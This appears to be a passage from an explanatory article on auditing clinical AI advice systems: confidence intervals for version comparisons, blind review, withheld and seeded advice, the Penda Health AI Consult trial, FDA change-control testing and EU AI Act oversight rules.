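The developer draws 400 random cases from each version's log and removes the advice and the clinician's response. Physicians then decide what each patient needed. The old version's advice matches their answer in 360 cases (90%) and the new version's in 336 (84%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 400) = 0.0237, or about 2.4 percentage points

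The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the new version is probably between 1.4 and 10.6 points less accurate. The developer should keep the old version, even though clinicians accept the new one's advice more often.

With only 100 cases per version and the same percentages, the interval would run from 3.3 points in the new version's favour to 15.3 points against it. Because this interval includes zero, a developer might wrongly conclude that the versions are equally good. It is safer to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, such as two points, and release the new version only if the interval rules out a larger loss. If both versions are right 90% of the time, ruling that out takes at least 1,700 cases per version.

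Running both versions on the same cases gives a more precise comparison with fewer cases. Suppose that in 400 cases, only the old version is right in 32 and only the new version is right in 8. The difference is again six points, but the interval narrows to between 3.0 and 9.0, and the physicians review 400 cases instead of 800. They judge the advice itself, so no clinician has to respond to the new version first.

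Physicians make mistakes too. If they misjudge the advice in a random 10% of cases, a true difference of six points will appear as 4.8 on average. Mistakes they share with the clinicians are a bigger problem. If everyone has learned the clinic's usual dose, the physicians will mark it as correct, and whichever version recommends it will score better in the audit.

### Sampling accepted, overridden and unshown advice

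The 400 cases from the new version include 352 acceptances and 48 overrides. Suppose the physicians' answers divide as follows.

| Clinician's response | Cases | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 352 | 304 | 48 |
| Overridden | 48 | 32 | 16 |

Wrong advice that clinicians accept can harm patients, while right advice that they override may disappear in later training. Here, two thirds of the overrides rejected good advice, but 48 cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true share could be anywhere from about 53% to 80%. The developer should therefore draw a separate sample of perhaps 200 overrides, which would narrow the margin of error to about 6.5 points. To get the overall accuracy, the developer then weights the results by how common each response is:

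0.88 × 86.4% + 0.12 × 66.7% = 84%

The audit also needs cases in which the system showed nothing, because a filter may have hidden good advice or the system may have missed a problem. Karraz and Shahin (2026) suggest in *MDEF-AI* that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, which they call AI omission trust. In their example, software finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it finds nothing, the radiologist may look less carefully, and the record of a missed nodule will show only a human oversight. They have not tested this hypothesis, but the log of responses could not reveal such a case anyway. The audit needs a large sample of cases where the system showed nothing, because if the system missed something in one of every 200, a sample of 100 would have a 61% chance of containing no misses.

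Averages can also hide where a version fails. Suppose that 300 of each version's 400 cases are easy and 100 are hard.

| | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 279 (93%) | 285 (95%) |
| Hard cases | 81 (81%) | 51 (51%) |
| All cases | 360 (90%) | 336 (84%) |

The new version is slightly better on easy cases and much worse on hard ones. The reviewers should rate difficulty without seeing the advice, because a case can look easy once someone has suggested an answer.

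Separating the results by operator experience shows which operators are more vulnerable to the system's errors. If experienced clinicians accepted 18 of the 30 wrong recommendations they received and newer clinicians accepted 30 of 34, the newer ones need more protection. But with only about 30 errors per group, the developer would want a larger sample before redesigning anything.

### Four sources of independent evidence

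| Source | Main cost | Where it is unsuitable | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second read | Experts' time | Matters of taste, such as which video to watch | Facts nobody recorded, and mistakes that experts share |
| Later outcome | Delay and large samples | Outcomes that the advice can change | Small effects |
| Randomly withheld advice | Some cases go without useful help | Warnings known to prevent serious harm | Mistakes that operators make with or without advice |
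| Seeded errors | Operators' time and trust | Live cases where nobody could stop the error in time | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

In a blind second read, an expert works from the record as it stood before the advice appeared, because later notes may repeat the advice. At ten minutes per case, 400 cases take about 67 hours, and having a second expert repeat a quarter of them brings the total to about 83 hours. Showing experts the advice and asking whether it is reasonable would be quicker, but automation bias could then affect them too. For a coding assistant, tests written before the suggestion appeared can do part of the checking with little effort, though they find only the faults they test for.

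A later outcome is an independent label only if the advice could not have changed it. A biopsy that the patient would have had anyway can show whether a scan reading was right. A hospital admission after treatment is harder to use, because the advice may have led to the treatment. Dropping such cases would remove many of the sickest patients.

Outcomes also arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four clinical AI systems at a large healthcare organisation, none of which was retrained during the study. Missing inputs and delayed data warned of declining performance earlier than outcomes did. A developer can monitor these signs daily without labels, but they show only that something has changed, not which advice was wrong.

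The developer can withhold advice at random by having the system store its recommendation without displaying it in, say, 5% of cases. The operator's decision is then an independent judgement, and comparing outcomes with those of the other 95% shows whether the advice helps. The screen should state that no advice is available. Otherwise, an operator may take the missing advice as a sign that all is well, and the decision won't be independent. Even then, someone who has used the system for years may decide differently from someone who never has.

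Seeding errors means replacing a few real recommendations with wrong ones and counting how many the operators catch, as Anthropic did when it put dangerous commands into testers' coding sessions. The result can show how many real errors operators miss. Suppose operators correctly override 40 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases and catch 40% of the seeded errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the system made 40 / 0.4 = 100 errors, and operators missed 60. But if real errors are harder to spot and operators catch only 20% of them, the system made 200.

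In a hospital, an overdose planted as a test could reach a patient if the software failed to cancel the order. Planting errors in simulated or past cases is safer, although clinicians who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully. The developer must also keep planted errors out of the training data, because any that clinicians accepted would become false labels.

### A field test in Kenya

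*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that combined withheld advice with blind review at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal but can leave the decision unchanged.

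In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, generating and logging its advice without showing it. Because Penda randomized clinicians rather than visits, clinicians could not carry what they had learned from the tool into visits without it. But this also limits the comparison to 106 clinicians, however many patients they see.

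Penda's main internal measure, the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved, resembled an override rate. After a month, this share was only slightly lower for clinicians who could see the alerts than for those who couldn't, so the alerts were changing few decisions. Penda could discover this only because it had logged the alerts it hid from the second group. Managers then coached the clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the share of unresolved alerts fell substantially.

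That fall could have meant that care improved or only that clinicians complied with the tool. To find out which, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, or that it existed. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The drop in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer visit with such an error in every 14.

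This is good evidence that the tool improved decisions, but the physicians saw only written records. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, and some of that fall may reflect fuller notes. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning, though the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoid alerts. OpenAI, whose model powers AI Consult, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians.

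The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that the physicians missed, or its ratings may favor the same choices as the related model that gave the advice. A developer who replaces blinded experts with a similar model therefore risks approving a system because the two models have the same biases.

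A later randomised trial tested whether patients did better. ReachMD reports that it enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better clinical decisions but no significant change in short-term outcomes. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could range from 0.4 percentage points in the tool's favour to 0.8 against it. The range is probably somewhat wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

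Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a small benefit. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients. For example, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%. Few developers could run a trial that large for every update, so they will usually have to rely on blind review to decide whether to release a new version, and use outcomes to check for large harms.

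### Marking data by what the operator had seen

Independent judgements are useful only if the developer can later tell them apart from the rest of the log. Each decision or label therefore needs a record of how it was made.

| Mark | How the judgement arose | Use as an independent label? |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice | The operator decided first and then saw the advice | Yes |
| Withheld | The system hid its advice at random | Yes |
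| Blind review | An expert judged the case without the advice | Yes |
| After advice | The operator had seen the advice | No |
| Unknown | Nobody recorded what the operator had seen | No |

The record should contain the system's version, the time the advice appeared and, for withheld advice, the probability of withholding, which the developer needs for propensity weighting. If an operator changes an answer after seeing the advice, the software should keep both answers.

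The mark also has to stay with the information when it is copied into other documents. A diagnosis that a doctor entered on the system's advice may reappear in a discharge letter and then in the patient's history at the next visit. A reviewer who reads that history has indirectly seen the advice.

When Penda audited an earlier version of AI Consult, it stored the necessary records separately for each of 100 random cases: the notes written before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes. Its quality team found no harmful advice in the 99 cases it could assess, although the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The review was not blind because the team could see the advice, but a new reviewer could use the stored first notes to judge the same cases blind.

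### Testing each update before release

A fixed test set is a collection of cases with independent labels that the developer never uses for training. Every new version has to pass a test on it before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has described such a test in detail. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. In an earlier edition of the guidance, the FDA recommends these steps:

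1. Keep the test cases separate from the training data, and prevent access to them during development.
2. Set the pass mark before the test.
3. Compare the new version with both the original version and the latest one.
4. If the new version fails and the failure cannot be resolved, record the failure and don't release the change.

Comparing each version only with the previous one would allow accuracy to decline slowly. If each update may lose one percentage point, ten updates could lower accuracy from 90% to 80% without failing a test. The comparison with the original version prevents this.

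A fixed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The cases also go out of date as treatments change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this also happens as the model's own outputs change the data.

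In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) tested each retrained model on a fixed tenth of the patients and on the next batch of new patients. The models predicted in which weeks 496 young people with type 1 diabetes would have severe high blood sugar. Retraining on all past data gave an average AUC of about 0.65, compared with about 0.60 for retraining on the latest batch alone.

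The study also counted how often a prediction flipped between versions. Two versions that are each right 84% of the time can disagree on up to 32% of yes-or-no cases if they make their mistakes on different patients. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of the older children and 1.3% of the younger ones, a difference that did not show in the overall AUC. These groups are small and the models were not very accurate, but counting flips takes almost no effort and gives the developer a list of cases to review before release.

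### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act has rules on both automation bias and feedback loops for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. It does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch the system's mistakes.

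*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make people aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and the working environment cause the bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since the clinicians in the study by Levy and colleagues mostly ignored warnings about low-confidence suggestions. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), standards bodies were still working out how to test for compliance. Seeded errors would be one direct way to test it.

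The European Commission's *Article 15* page covers systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The article does not prescribe a method. Its wording clearly covers a system that updates itself, but it is less clear whether it covers one that its developer retrains and re-releases every month.

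Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both:

- For high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the rules apply from 2 December 2027.
- For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028.
- Systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

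Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the lack of technical standards. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that medical devices did not get the exemption their makers wanted. However, the Commission may limit particular duties where existing product law gives equal protection.

In the United States, the FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer doesn't have to submit a plan for future changes. But a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will probably need a new application. The earlier edition also includes the question of whether the labels are the best available way to establish the truth. That standard would be hard to meet with a log of acceptances where blind review is possible. Bilionis and colleagues cite research that found few approved devices with any reported retraining after release, so regulators have little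 experience with systems that learn from operators.

### Is a clinician in the loop enough?

Both sets of rules rely partly on a clinician to catch the system's mistakes. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in The BMJ, argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on the clinician's review as a failsafe. In the paper's example, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid lump and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's rating could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. To override it, the specialist has to complete extra documentation and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

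A viewpoint in The Lancet, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), likewise argues that time pressure and automation bias often make human review a formality. Clinicians may even make the result worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people using them on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tasks are only part of a doctor's work.

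Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, still consider human involvement imperative. The best reason to involve clinicians is that they can know things the system doesn't. They can also notice a fault on the day it appears, as the child welfare workers in Allegheny County did, while an audit may not find it for months. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that sets four conditions for effective oversight by clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

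These arguments are compatible, because clinician review can be useful without being a reliable safeguard. If advice is wrong 16% of the time and clinicians catch half of the errors, eight wrong recommendations per 100 get through. The same number get through if the advice is wrong 10% of the time and clinicians catch only a fifth of the errors. Before relying on clinicians to make up for less accurate advice, a developer should measure what share of errors they catch under normal working conditions.
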